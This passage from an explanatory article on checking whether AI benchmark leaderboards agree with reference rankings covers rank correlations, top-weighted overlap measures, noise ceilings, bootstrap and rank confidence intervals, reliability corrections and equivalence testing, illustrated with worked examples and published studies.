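Tau depended heavily on the reference benchmark. Version 2 of Alpaca, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.57 with one reference and 0.82 with another. A researcher who required a tau of at least 0.7 could therefore have accepted or rejected the benchmark depending on which reference they chose.

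Agreement between benchmarks also depended on which models were compared. It was lower for models with adjacent ranks than for models from across the whole range, and lower for the top five than for the top 15. With only a few models, tau had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across selections, so a tester who found a tau of 0.6 could easily have found 0.35 or 0.85 with different models.

When Perlitz and colleagues divided the models into tiers, tau was just under 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top. Scores in the bottom tier were more spread out, which makes the models' order easier to reproduce. This doesn't explain why agreement was lower in the middle than at the top, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion about that difference. They also treated every benchmark's scores as exact, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

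Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data, so a Pearson correlation of 0.9 in one paper may represent no better agreement than a Kendall correlation of 0.7 in another.

Perlitz and colleagues mention a new benchmark whose makers validated it against Alpaca with six models of three sizes. If there were two models of each size and the larger model always scored higher on both benchmarks, the benchmarks would agree on 12 of the 15 pairs because of size alone. Tau would be 0.6 even if they disagreed on every pair of equal size.

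Rank agreement also depends on which current leaderboard is used as the reference. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dialogue games and compared the English ranking of five of them with their rankings on other leaderboards. Tau was 0.60 with LMArena's human votes, 0.40 with the science questions in GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, a test of web research.

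Hakimov and colleagues argue that this pattern is expected if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss. However, five models form only ten pairs, and the four results mean that eight, seven, six and five of those pairs were in the same order. About 12% of random orders of five models would produce a tau of 0.60 or more. One model can also have a large effect. Nemotron-3-Ultra ranked third in the games but 91st on LMArena. If it was last of the five there, its position reversed two pairs, which is the entire difference between 0.60 and perfect agreement. Hakimov and colleagues call the coefficients descriptive rather than significant.

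### Making the test more stable

Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing against a pool of several reference benchmarks instead of one, which reduces the influence of any one benchmark's peculiarities. They also recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random so that the tester can't pick models on which the benchmarks happen to agree. They advise reporting agreement at several levels of detail, such as across the whole range of models and within small groups of models with neighbouring ranks. They would judge the result against the agreement that other benchmarks achieve, instead of a fixed number.

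With these changes, the standard deviation of the results fell from 0.31 to 0.10. Perlitz and colleagues built the procedure into a software package that suggests models to test and produces the report. They also published a leaderboard that ranks benchmarks by their agreement with the pooled reference across random groups of 20 models.

Ten models may still be too few. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which develops a price index for AI services, treats a correlation between two benchmarks as no evidence either way if they share fewer than 20 models. The only negative correlation in its comparison was between two mathematics benchmarks that shared 11 models.

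Pooling makes the result steadier, but it also changes what the tester is measuring. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well an average of two benchmarks can represent both. If the two have a Pearson correlation of r, and the tester combines their standardised scores with positive weights, the lower of the average's correlations with them can't exceed

√((1 + r)/2)

For r = 0.5 the limit is 0.87, which is close enough for many purposes. For r = −0.64 it is 0.42, so the pooled ranking would be a poor guide to either benchmark. Near-duplicates such as BBH and MMLU-Pro rank models almost identically, so a pool that includes both gives their shared ranking double weight. The tester should therefore check how well the reference benchmarks agree before pooling them.

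The models in Perlitz and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, so its coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. Testers can still apply its procedure to current models.

### How much agreement is enough

Qian and colleagues use fixed cut-offs. They calculate a benchmark's average tau with the other benchmarks in its domain, such as mathematics, and call a value above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.4 low. They give no reason for these numbers. Perlitz and colleagues use a relative threshold instead:

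z = (a − m) / s

Here a is the new benchmark's agreement with the pooled reference, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of other benchmarks' agreement with the same reference. A z of 0 means the new benchmark agrees with the reference as well as the other benchmarks do on average.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions. If other benchmarks have an average tau of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new benchmark with a tau of 0.75 passes the fixed cut-off of 0.7, but its agreement is unusually low (z = −2). If the others average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a new benchmark with a tau of 0.65 fails the cut-off even though its agreement is above average (z = +1.5).

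A fixed cut-off is useful because a tester can announce it before seeing the results and because it has a concrete meaning. Without ties, a tau of 0.7 means that 85% of pairs have the same order, and 0.4 means 70%. However, estimates are often too imprecise to place a benchmark in one of Qian and colleagues' categories. They calculated 95% intervals, roughly the range of values compatible with their data, for all 15 benchmarks. Every interval includes 0.7, and five also include 0.4. For DROP, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.90, so its agreement could be low, moderate or high. SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, has a "high" value of 0.79 in their main table, but its correlations with the other four benchmarks in its domain average about 0.65, which is "moderate".

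Some benchmarks would fail a cut-off of 0.7 even when compared with another run of the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues ran benchmarks that also appear in HELM, an established collection of model results, and compared their model rankings with HELM's. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.55 if scores follow a normal distribution. On four benchmarks that required answers to match a label exactly, the average Spearman correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and Desai and colleagues' prompts did not.

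A benchmark can also fail a fixed cut-off because of the models it was tried on. *The Price of Intelligence* required a rank correlation of 0.7 between two statistical estimates of models' ability on each of five benchmarks, and two benchmarks failed. One was a set of chess puzzles taken by 20 models of similar ability, where even plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.21 with one of the estimates. The other had 11 usable questions.

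Individual models can still move far when a ranking passes a strict cut-off. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from their leaderboard's average of six benchmarks, the new ranking had a tau of 0.95 with the old one. Yet 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places, and the leader fell to fourth. A move of 100 places is about 2% of the list, but it would matter to someone choosing among the models near the top.

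The relative threshold handles the range of models better, as long as the tester uses the same models for every benchmark, because a narrow range then lowers the peers' agreement as well as the new benchmark's. However, the result depends on the peers. A poor new benchmark will look normal if the peers agree poorly with the pool, and a sound benchmark of a slightly different skill will look like a failure if the peers are near-copies of one another. A peer in the pool is also partly compared with itself, so the tester should leave it out of the pool when calculating its agreement.

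A relative threshold is therefore useful for spotting unusual benchmarks, but not for deciding whether a ranking is accurate enough to use. That depends on which mistakes would cause problems. A company that wants to screen out weak models could require 95% pairwise accuracy for models at least 100 Elo points apart and ignore closer pairs. The invented generated benchmark would pass, since it orders all 22 of those pairs correctly. A company choosing among the top four models would have to reject it, because it orders only one of their six pairs correctly.

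## Agreement about the best models: top-k overlap

A company choosing a model will usually buy one or two, so it cares almost only about the first few rows of a leaderboard. Kendall's tau treats a swap between the two worst models the same as a swap between the two best. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) illustrates the problem with rankings of eight search systems. One ranking (4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8) matches the generated benchmark's order in the invented table. Another (1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6) scrambles only the bottom half. Both have a tau of 0.64 with the true order, but only the second puts the best system first.

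### Counting the shared models

Top-k overlap is the number of models that are in the top k on both leaderboards, divided by k. The Jaccard index, which *Don't Measure Once* (2026) uses to compare the results of AI search engines, divides the same number by the count of models in either top k. If the two lists share m models,

overlap = m / k

Jaccard index = m / (2k − m)

The Jaccard index is lower except when the lists share everything or nothing, so a reader should check which of the two a paper reports. For the eight invented models the results are:

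| k | Models in both top k | Overlap | Jaccard index | Overlap expected by chance |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | M1, M3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 4 | M1, M2, M3, M4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 4, so a tester who reports only one value of k could call the generated benchmark either a failure or a complete success. Overlap is perfect at k = 4 because both leaderboards have a gap of more than 100 points just below fourth place, so small errors can't change which models are in the top four. Overlap also ignores order within the top k, as Yilmaz and colleagues point out, so it is 1 even though five of the six pairs among those four models are reversed.

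The fairest k is the number of models the reader plans to buy or try, chosen before anyone sees the results. If readers need different values of k, the tester can publish the overlap for every k.

### What chance would produce

If the generated leaderboard were in random order, each of the reference benchmark's k best models would have a k/n chance of landing in its top k, where n is the number of models. The expected overlap is therefore k/n, or 0.375 for three models out of eight. The probability of exactly m matches is

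C(k, m) × C(n − k, k − m) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For k = 3 and n = 8, two matches have a probability of 15/56 and three have 1/56. Two or more matches therefore arise by chance 29% of the time, which makes the overlap of 0.67 very weak evidence. All four matches at k = 4 would arise by chance only once in 70 times.

Random order is an easy standard to beat. Adding eight weak models to the bottom of both leaderboards would cut the chance that a random order gives two or more matches at k = 3 from 29% to 7%, even though the top would be unchanged. A stricter baseline assumes that the generated benchmark can pick out the four strong models but orders them at random. Any two sets of three drawn from the same four models share at least two, so the expected overlap under this baseline is 0.75, and the observed 0.67 is the lowest value possible.

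### Ties at the cut-off

Suppose again that the generated benchmark gives M1 to M4 identical ratings. Its top three is undefined, so the overlap depends on how the tester fills the three places. Sorting tied models by name gives M1, M2 and M3, which is a perfect match only because of their names. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that this kind of tie-breaking inflates agreement between search results, because tied items appear in the same order on both lists.

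They describe two better methods for handling ties. One averages over every possible order of the tied models. Each of the four has a 3/4 chance of being in the top three, so the expected overlap is 0.75. The other includes all four and divides the number of shared models by the average size of the two lists, which gives 3/3.5 = 0.86. Including every tied model makes sense when the models really are equal. But ties on a leaderboard usually mean that the benchmark was too small to reveal the models' order, so averaging is normally the better choice.

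### Measures that give the top more weight

Some measures avoid a single cut-off by combining the overlaps at several depths. Average overlap is the mean of the overlaps from k = 1 down to a chosen depth. In the invented example, the average overlap to depth 4 is (0 + 0 + 0.67 + 1)/4 = 0.42. A model counts at every depth from the point where it appears on both lists, so mistakes about the leader lower the average more than mistakes about fourth place.

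Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap for lists that may be incomplete or share only some items, such as the results of two search engines. With A₁, A₂ and so on for the overlaps at each depth,

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

The persistence parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader who has looked at one row goes on to the next. RBO is the expected overlap at the row where the reader stops. With p = 0.5, the reader looks at two rows on average, and first place carries 69% of the total weight. With p = 0.9, the reader looks at ten rows on average, and first place carries 26%. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) sets p so that the top 10% of systems carry 75% of the weight, which at least gives a reason for the choice.

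The formula sums over infinitely many depths, but a leaderboard has a finite number of models. Once both lists include all eight models, the overlap is 1 at every further depth, and a tester has to add this remainder. With p = 0.9, the invented example scores 0.78 with the remainder and 0.35 without it. Even two identical lists of eight would score only 0.57 without it. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes software that reports a range instead. The software's formulas give 0.59 to 0.78 here because they allow for unseen items below the end of each list. The upper figure is correct when the list of models is complete.

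AP correlation, proposed by Yilmaz and colleagues, is a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to mistakes near the top. For each position i on the generated leaderboard from the second down, let C(i) be the number of models above it that the reference benchmark also ranks above that model. Then

τ_AP = 2/(n − 1) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

In the invented example, M3 in second place and M1 in third should each beat every model above them, so they contribute 0. M2 in fourth place is correctly below one of the three models above it, so it contributes 1/3. The other four models contribute 1 each. The sum is 4.33, so τ_AP = 2/7 × 4.33 − 1 = 0.24.

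When mistakes are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation equals Kendall's tau on average. An AP correlation of 0.24 with a tau of 0.64 therefore suggests that the mistakes are concentrated at the top. AP correlation also depends on which list is the reference, and swapping the two leaderboards raises it to 0.43. For lists with ties, *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) gives two versions that correspond to tau-a and tau-b.

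The table shows these measures for the two orders from the start of this section. The last column gives the average result for a random order of eight models.

| Measure | Top four scrambled | Bottom four scrambled | Random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kendall's tau | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Average overlap to depth 4 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
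| AP correlation | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0 |

An RBO of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.71 that random order averages. The random average is high because, with so few models, most of the weight at p = 0.9 falls on depths where the lists must overlap heavily. AP correlation is easier to interpret on a short leaderboard because its chance value is always 0.

### The cost of picking the wrong winner

Unlike these measures, selection loss measures how much worse a buyer's chosen model is than the best one. It is the reference rating of the true best model minus the reference rating of the model that leads the generated leaderboard. In the invented example, M1 has a reference rating of 1300 and M4 has 1270, so the loss is 30 points. Picking one of the eight models at random would give an average loss of about 158 points.

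The loss is small even though the overlap at k = 1 is zero, because that overlap measures only whether the two leaderboards have the same top model. When several models are nearly equal, a tiny error can change the leader, but the buyer loses almost nothing. Conversely, if a generated leaderboard began with M8, M1 and M2, its overlap at k = 3 would still be 0.67, but a buyer who chose its top model would lose 450 points.

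Buyers who can run their own trials may lose less. If the company tests the generated benchmark's top two models and correctly identifies the better one, it chooses M3 and loses 20 points. If it tests the top three, it chooses M1 and loses nothing.

### High overall agreement, different winners

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have documented this problem for decades. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), research groups run their systems on the same queries, and people judge which of the retrieved documents are relevant. These judgments are expensive, so researchers have tried many cheaper substitutes and compared the resulting system rankings with the official one. They often treat two rankings with a tau of 0.9 as effectively equivalent.

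Yilmaz and colleagues found cases in which tau was much higher over all systems than among the best ones. When they used only judgments of the first document that each system returned, tau was 0.73 over all the systems in one year's conference, 0.96 among the ten worst and −0.38 among the ten best. A random order of ten systems would give a value that low about 8% of the time, so the negative sign may be due to chance, but these judgments clearly failed to identify the best systems. Using the first six documents raised the overall tau to 0.90, but tau among the ten best was still only 0.16.

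In another case, the researchers kept only the judgments of documents that a single human-assisted search had found. The overall tau was 0.95, but the system ranked first was actually the 11th best. AP correlation was lower, at 0.86. The selection loss was moderate at most, at less than 0.09, because the twelve best systems all had true scores between 0.29 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rankings can disagree about the best systems partly because those systems find things that others miss. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls that in early experiments with automatic judgments, the best systems looked as bad as the worst because both returned documents that no other system had found. A generated benchmark could have a similar flaw if a model wrote its answer key, since a stronger model would lose marks wherever it was right and the key was wrong.

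The question became urgent when language models began to judge relevance. At TREC 2024, a tool called UMBRELA used a language model to grade passages for 75 entries. Its ranking of the entries had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from human judgments, and a group of researchers that included the tool's developers concluded that model judgments could replace human ones. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau for the entries that the human judges had ranked highest:

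| Entries compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The human judges ranked UMBRELA's top system fifth, and UMBRELA ranked theirs sixth, so the overlap at k = 1 was zero. Clarke's team had entered a system designed to exploit model judges. It used GPT-4o to grade and reorder passages from 15 preliminary searches, and came fifth with UMBRELA but 28th with the human judges. This entry can't explain the low tau among the human judges' top 20, because it wasn't one of them.

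Clarke and Dietz then simulated every entrant using UMBRELA to reorder its results. The reordering improved the systems by human standards. But when UMBRELA also graded them, tau fell to 0.63 in the top 60 and 0.38 in the top ten. UMBRELA scored twelve systems above 0.95, while human judges gave the same systems only 0.68 to 0.72. Tau was −0.40 in the top five, although a random order would do at least as badly about a quarter of the time.

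The case against model judges is weaker than it looks from these figures. People had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that statistical noise could explain some of the differences. Tau also tends to fall in any group of similar systems, as Perlitz and colleagues found when they compared the top five language models with the top 15. A second set of human judges might have disagreed about the leaders too. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test of 15 search systems, replacing the reference judgments with those of one human annotator moved the third-best system to ninth. That ranking used the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, which is a coarse measure because one document can change a query's score by ten percentage points.

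Later work left the dispute partly open. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) calls it an open question whether model judges can reliably detect small but meaningful differences between strong systems. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers with differing views, including Clarke and Nick Craswell, a co-author of the disputed study. It points out that even good agreement about today's best systems may not carry over to future ones, which are likely to rely more on language models. A generated benchmark has the same problem when its makers validate it on old models and buyers use it to choose among new ones. The TREC comparison was also easier in one respect, because it changed only the judgments and kept the same queries, whereas a generated benchmark usually changes the tasks as well.

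## Rank stability and the limits set by noise

Running the same benchmark twice rarely produces exactly the same leaderboard, so part of any disagreement between a generated benchmark and a human-designed one is noise. This noise would remain even if both benchmarks measured the same ability, and the highest agreement it allows is called the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.8 between the two leaderboards is poor if each correlates at 0.98 with a repeat of itself, but it is close to the best possible if each correlates at only 0.82.

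In general, a tester can't expect two equally noisy benchmarks to agree with each other better than each agrees with a repeat of itself. The disagreement between them also overstates the error in each one, because it includes errors from both. *STRABLE* shows that two large benchmarks disagree with each other on about twice as many pairs of models as either does with the ranking that unlimited tasks would give.

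### Sources of noise

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its makers could have used, and a different sample would give different scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, compared this source of noise with the variation between runs. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. If a model's chance of success has a variance of b between tasks, and its results have an average variance of w between runs of the same task, the variance of its score over N tasks and R runs is

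(b + w/R) / N

For GPT-4.1, b was 0.188 and w was 0.055. Running each problem once gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Unlimited runs of each problem would reduce this only to 4.4 points, while doubling the number of problems would reduce it to 3.5. Repetition helps so little because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems.

Scores can vary much more between runs when agents do the tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the judge, which wrote new grading criteria each time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' scores varied even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable.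 *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point improvement in a coding agent takes about 9 runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

Repeated runs can also vary more than standard formulas assume, which statisticians call overdispersion. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, studied it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. Their basic statistical model calculates the chance of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and treats runs as independent. An extended version that lets this chance vary fitted both benchmarks much better. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, so a leaderboard's error bars can be too narrow even when its order is stable.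 *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, also found that repeated attempts resembled one another more than independent attempts would.

Elo leaderboards add noise from the choice of opponents and from chance events within each contest. *ArtifactArena* (2026), in which models design artifacts that compete against each other, replayed its tournament with new random events. The two rankings of 21 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.984, and 201 of 210 pairs kept their order. The replay reused each model's original design, so it didn't measure how much the ranking would change if the models designed again. Perlitz and colleagues drew different small groups of models and found that the choice of models matters too.

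A generated benchmark has a further source of noise, because running the generator again produces different tasks. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests reasoning with rules that have exceptions, evaluated eight models on 20 fresh sets of tasks. About 95% of the variation in scores recurred from set to set. This figure includes differences between test conditions as well as between models, and covers only easy tasks, so the ranking of the models may be less stable than it suggests. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scores varied little over ten runs of a generator of coding problems. The paper compares this variation with the average score, but the stability of a ranking depends on how the variation compares with the gaps between models.

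Using a different model as the generator is a harder test. *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of epidemiology questions, replaced its generator and compared the old and new rankings of 13 models. The Spearman correlations were 0.86 and 0.81 on two parts of the benchmark. The new questions came from only 50 articles per part, so noise may explain some of the difference. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge conversations written by another model. When a second model wrote the conversations, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the old one. Leaving out the two generators raised this to 0.979, so they seem to account for most of the change.

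### The bootstrap

A tester could measure the noise from tasks directly by writing many benchmarks of the same kind, but this would be expensive. The bootstrap imitates it with the tasks already available:

1. Draw N tasks at random from the benchmark's N tasks, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate every model's score or rating from this draw, using the same tasks for all models.
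3. Record the new ranking.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of a model's ranks show how much its position depends on the tasks.

A draw with many hard tasks lowers every model's score, so using the same draw for all models keeps most of that shift out of the gaps between them. All runs of a task must also be drawn together. Zhou and colleagues checked this in simulations with 99 problems and five runs of each. When they treated the 495 results as independent, their 95% intervals contained the true score only 60% to 72% of the time. Bootstrap intervals that drew whole problems contained it about 95% of the time. On the real leaderboard, this bootstrap method could not determine which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs.

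*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns against the common formula that assumes average scores follow a normal distribution, because it usually gives intervals that are far too narrow on small benchmarks. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, however, the formula came close to the correct coverage when it grouped runs of the same problem. With 99 problems, ignoring that grouping was a bigger mistake than assuming a normal distribution.

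Some testers instead draw a smaller set of tasks. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) ranked the top ten models on random halves of an 899-question test. These rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the full ranking, and the leader stayed first 94% of the time. But each half is part of the full test, so two separate benchmarks of that size would agree less.

In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 social games, such as Werewolf and Liar's Dice. They ranked the models separately on each of the 18 competitive games and used the bootstrap to test how stable each ranking was. In 17 of these games, the median Spearman correlation between a resampled ranking and the original was at least 0.90. In Dead Last, a game of alliances and elimination votes, it was 0.66, even though the models played more rounds of it than of any other game. The true stability may be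 somewhat lower, because they resampled individual results between pairs of players, and several of these can come from the same round and so aren't independent.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, use a different method that builds each model's rank interval from comparisons with every other model. For each pair, they test whether either model is significantly better. With N models and 1 as the top rank, a model's interval then runs from

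best possible rank = 1 + the number of models significantly better than it

to

worst possible rank = N − the number of models significantly worse than it

Making many comparisons increases the risk of a false result, so the tests need a stricter threshold. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction. With seven comparisons and an allowed error rate of 2.5% in each direction, the strongest result must have a p-value below 2.5%/7, the next one below 2.5%/6, and so on until a result misses its threshold.

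They applied the method to 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 different wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a single possible rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample gave clear ranks again. The choice of subjects therefore created more uncertainty than the wording of the prompts. The same may be true of generated benchmarks that take many questions from each source document, so their makers should resample documents as well as questions.

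In the invented example, suppose every rating has a standard error of 15 points and the errors are independent. The gap between two models on the same leaderboard then has a standard error of √(15² + 15²), or about 21 points. Gaps of 30 points or less are not significant, and gaps of 80 points or more are significant even after Holm's correction. Both leaderboards therefore give the same intervals: ranks 1 to 4 for each of M1 to M4, and a single rank for each of the other models.

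### Split-half reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the tester repeated the measurement. A tester can estimate it from a single benchmark by randomly dividing the tasks into two halves, scoring the models on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

Each half has only half the tasks, so this correlation underestimates the reliability of the full benchmark. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the difference:

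reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. If r is 0.80, the full benchmark has a reliability of 1.6/1.8 = 0.89. The formula assumes that the halves are equally noisy and measure the same thing. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes that it is only approximate for rank correlations.

SocialGym's overall ranking had a reliability of 0.97 by this method. He and colleagues also split the tournament in two non-random ways. The Spearman correlation was 0.88 between ratings from earlier and later deals, and 0.93 between ratings from early and late seats. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o came first and second in every half. Rankings for individual types of game were less reliable, at 0.68 for economic games and 0.55 for social strategy games. Each of these types includes only two competitive games.

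### Correcting a correlation for noise

The psychologist Charles Spearman published a way to estimate what the correlation between two measures would be without noise. His correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the noise ceiling:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose a generated benchmark has a reliability of 0.8, a human-designed one has a reliability of 0.9, and the correlation between them is 0.67. The ceiling is √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85, so the corrected correlation is 0.67/0.85 = 0.79. Noise explains part of the disagreement, but the two benchmarks still seem to measure somewhat different things.

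If one of the two measures has no noise, the ceiling on their correlation is the square root of the other's reliability, which is higher than the reliability. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a language model predicted how strongly answers to different survey questions would depend on people's ideology. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the results from half of the respondents, although the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other. This is possible because the predictions had no sampling noise, so the ceiling was √0.35, or about 0.59.

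The ceiling also helps to show when noise can't explain a disagreement. SocialGym's bluffing games correlated at 0.47 with the overall ranking, but their reliability of 0.90 would have allowed a correlation of about 0.95, so bluffing games do produce a different order for these ten models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same reasoning in a study of how irrelevant text in a prompt changes which questions a model answers correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the pattern of changes had a reliability of at least 0.75 for each of eight models. Noise alone would not have hidden a strong relationship between the models' patterns, yet they were almost unrelated.

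### When the correction misleads

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied it to two measures of how difficult images are for a model to learn, and got impossible correlations above 1 for 70 of 100 types of image. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings of different occupations had a reliability of only 0.093, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. The interval reported for the correlation between halves allows ceilings from about 0.14 to 0.40, so a corrected correlation could nearly triple depending on which end the tester used.

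Mixing half-length and full-length results is another mistake. The reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 in the worked case correspond to correlations between halves of 0.67 and 0.82. Using these half-length figures without the Spearman-Brown step would give a corrected correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.79. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) used half-length reliabilities this way, so it calls its adjusted value a diagnostic instead of an estimate of the true correlation.

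Spearman's method also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If one judge grades both benchmarks and favours long answers, that preference raises the same models on both leaderboards. It also affects every half of each benchmark, so it counts towards their reliability, and no correction based on reliability can remove it. In SocialGym, the errors overlap because the social strategy games count towards the overall ranking they are compared with. The games had a correlation of 0.85 with that ranking, although their reliability of 0.55 implies a ceiling of 0.74. Dividing 0.85 by 0.74 gives a corrected correlation of 1.15, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The reliability of just two games is also hard to estimate.

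Even a sound correction for noise only estimates how well the two leaderboards would agree with unlimited tasks and runs. A buyer has to choose a model using the noisy leaderboards, so the tester should report the observed correlation as well.

### Whether M1 and M4 really changed places

On the human-designed benchmark M1 is 30 points ahead of M4, and on the generated one it is 20 points behind. The gap changes by 50 points. Four ratings contribute to this change, each with a standard error of 15, so its standard error is

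√(4 × 15²) = 30 points

The measured change in the gap between M1 and M4 is 1.67 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, and its 95% interval runs from −9 to 109 points. The data don't establish that the gap changed at all, even though this pair was one of the two with the largest change among the 28 pairs.

Establishing a reversal requires M1 to be significantly ahead on one leaderboard and significantly behind on the other. A significant change in the gap isn't enough, because a lead can shrink from 80 points to 30 without the order changing. If the observed gaps are correct, establishing a reversal would take about 1.9 times as much data on the human-designed benchmark and 4.3 times as much on the generated one.

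Noise could also explain the rest of the reshuffling. If M1 to M4 were equal in ability, their order on each leaderboard would be random, and two random orders of four models differ on at least five of the six pairs one time in six. The tau of −0.67 among these models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in how the benchmarks rank them.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't prove agreement

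Concluding that the two benchmarks agree about M1 and M4 would be equally wrong, because the interval for the change includes 100 points as well as zero. A benchmark with few tasks would have such wide intervals that its results would rarely differ significantly from another benchmark's, so its makers could pass this test by collecting less data.

Showing agreement requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the tester chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, called the margin. The test assumes that the true difference is larger than the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must fall within the margin.

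With a margin of 30 points, M1 and M4 fail the equivalence test because the 90% interval for the change in their gap runs from 1 to 99 points. They would have failed even with an observed change of zero, since the interval would still have extended 49 points either way. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true change is zero, the tester would need about 8.6 times as much data on both benchmarks. To test the whole leaderboard, the tester similarly announces the lowest acceptable correlation, and the lower end of the interval for the observed correlation has to exceed it.

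Neuhof and Benjamini use a margin for the opposite purpose, to test whether one model beats another by more than two percentage points of accuracy, which would make the difference large enough to matter. With this margin, they found overlapping rank intervals on MMLU whether they treated answers, subjects or prompts as the sample. The overlap means the data didn't show a meaningful difference between some models, but it doesn't show that those models are equivalent.

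### How little six models can show

*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a generated benchmark for research agents, which search the web and write reports. A model builds questions and grading criteria from current web pages, judges pairs of answers, and asks harder questions until one agent clearly wins. The researchers compared the resulting Elo ratings of six agents with those on Search Arena, which come from human votes. The two rankings differed only in the order of the fifth and sixth agents, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

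A random order would do this well less than 1% of the time, so the agreement is probably real. Its size is much less certain. A rough 95% interval for a Spearman correlation ρ from n models comes from converting it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

then adding and subtracting 1.96 × 1.06/√(n − 3), and converting both ends back. For 0.94 and six models, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.99. The formula is unreliable for so few models, and it treats them as a random sample, whereas Gao and colleagues chose leading models from different companies. The interval still gives a fair idea of how little six models can show about others.

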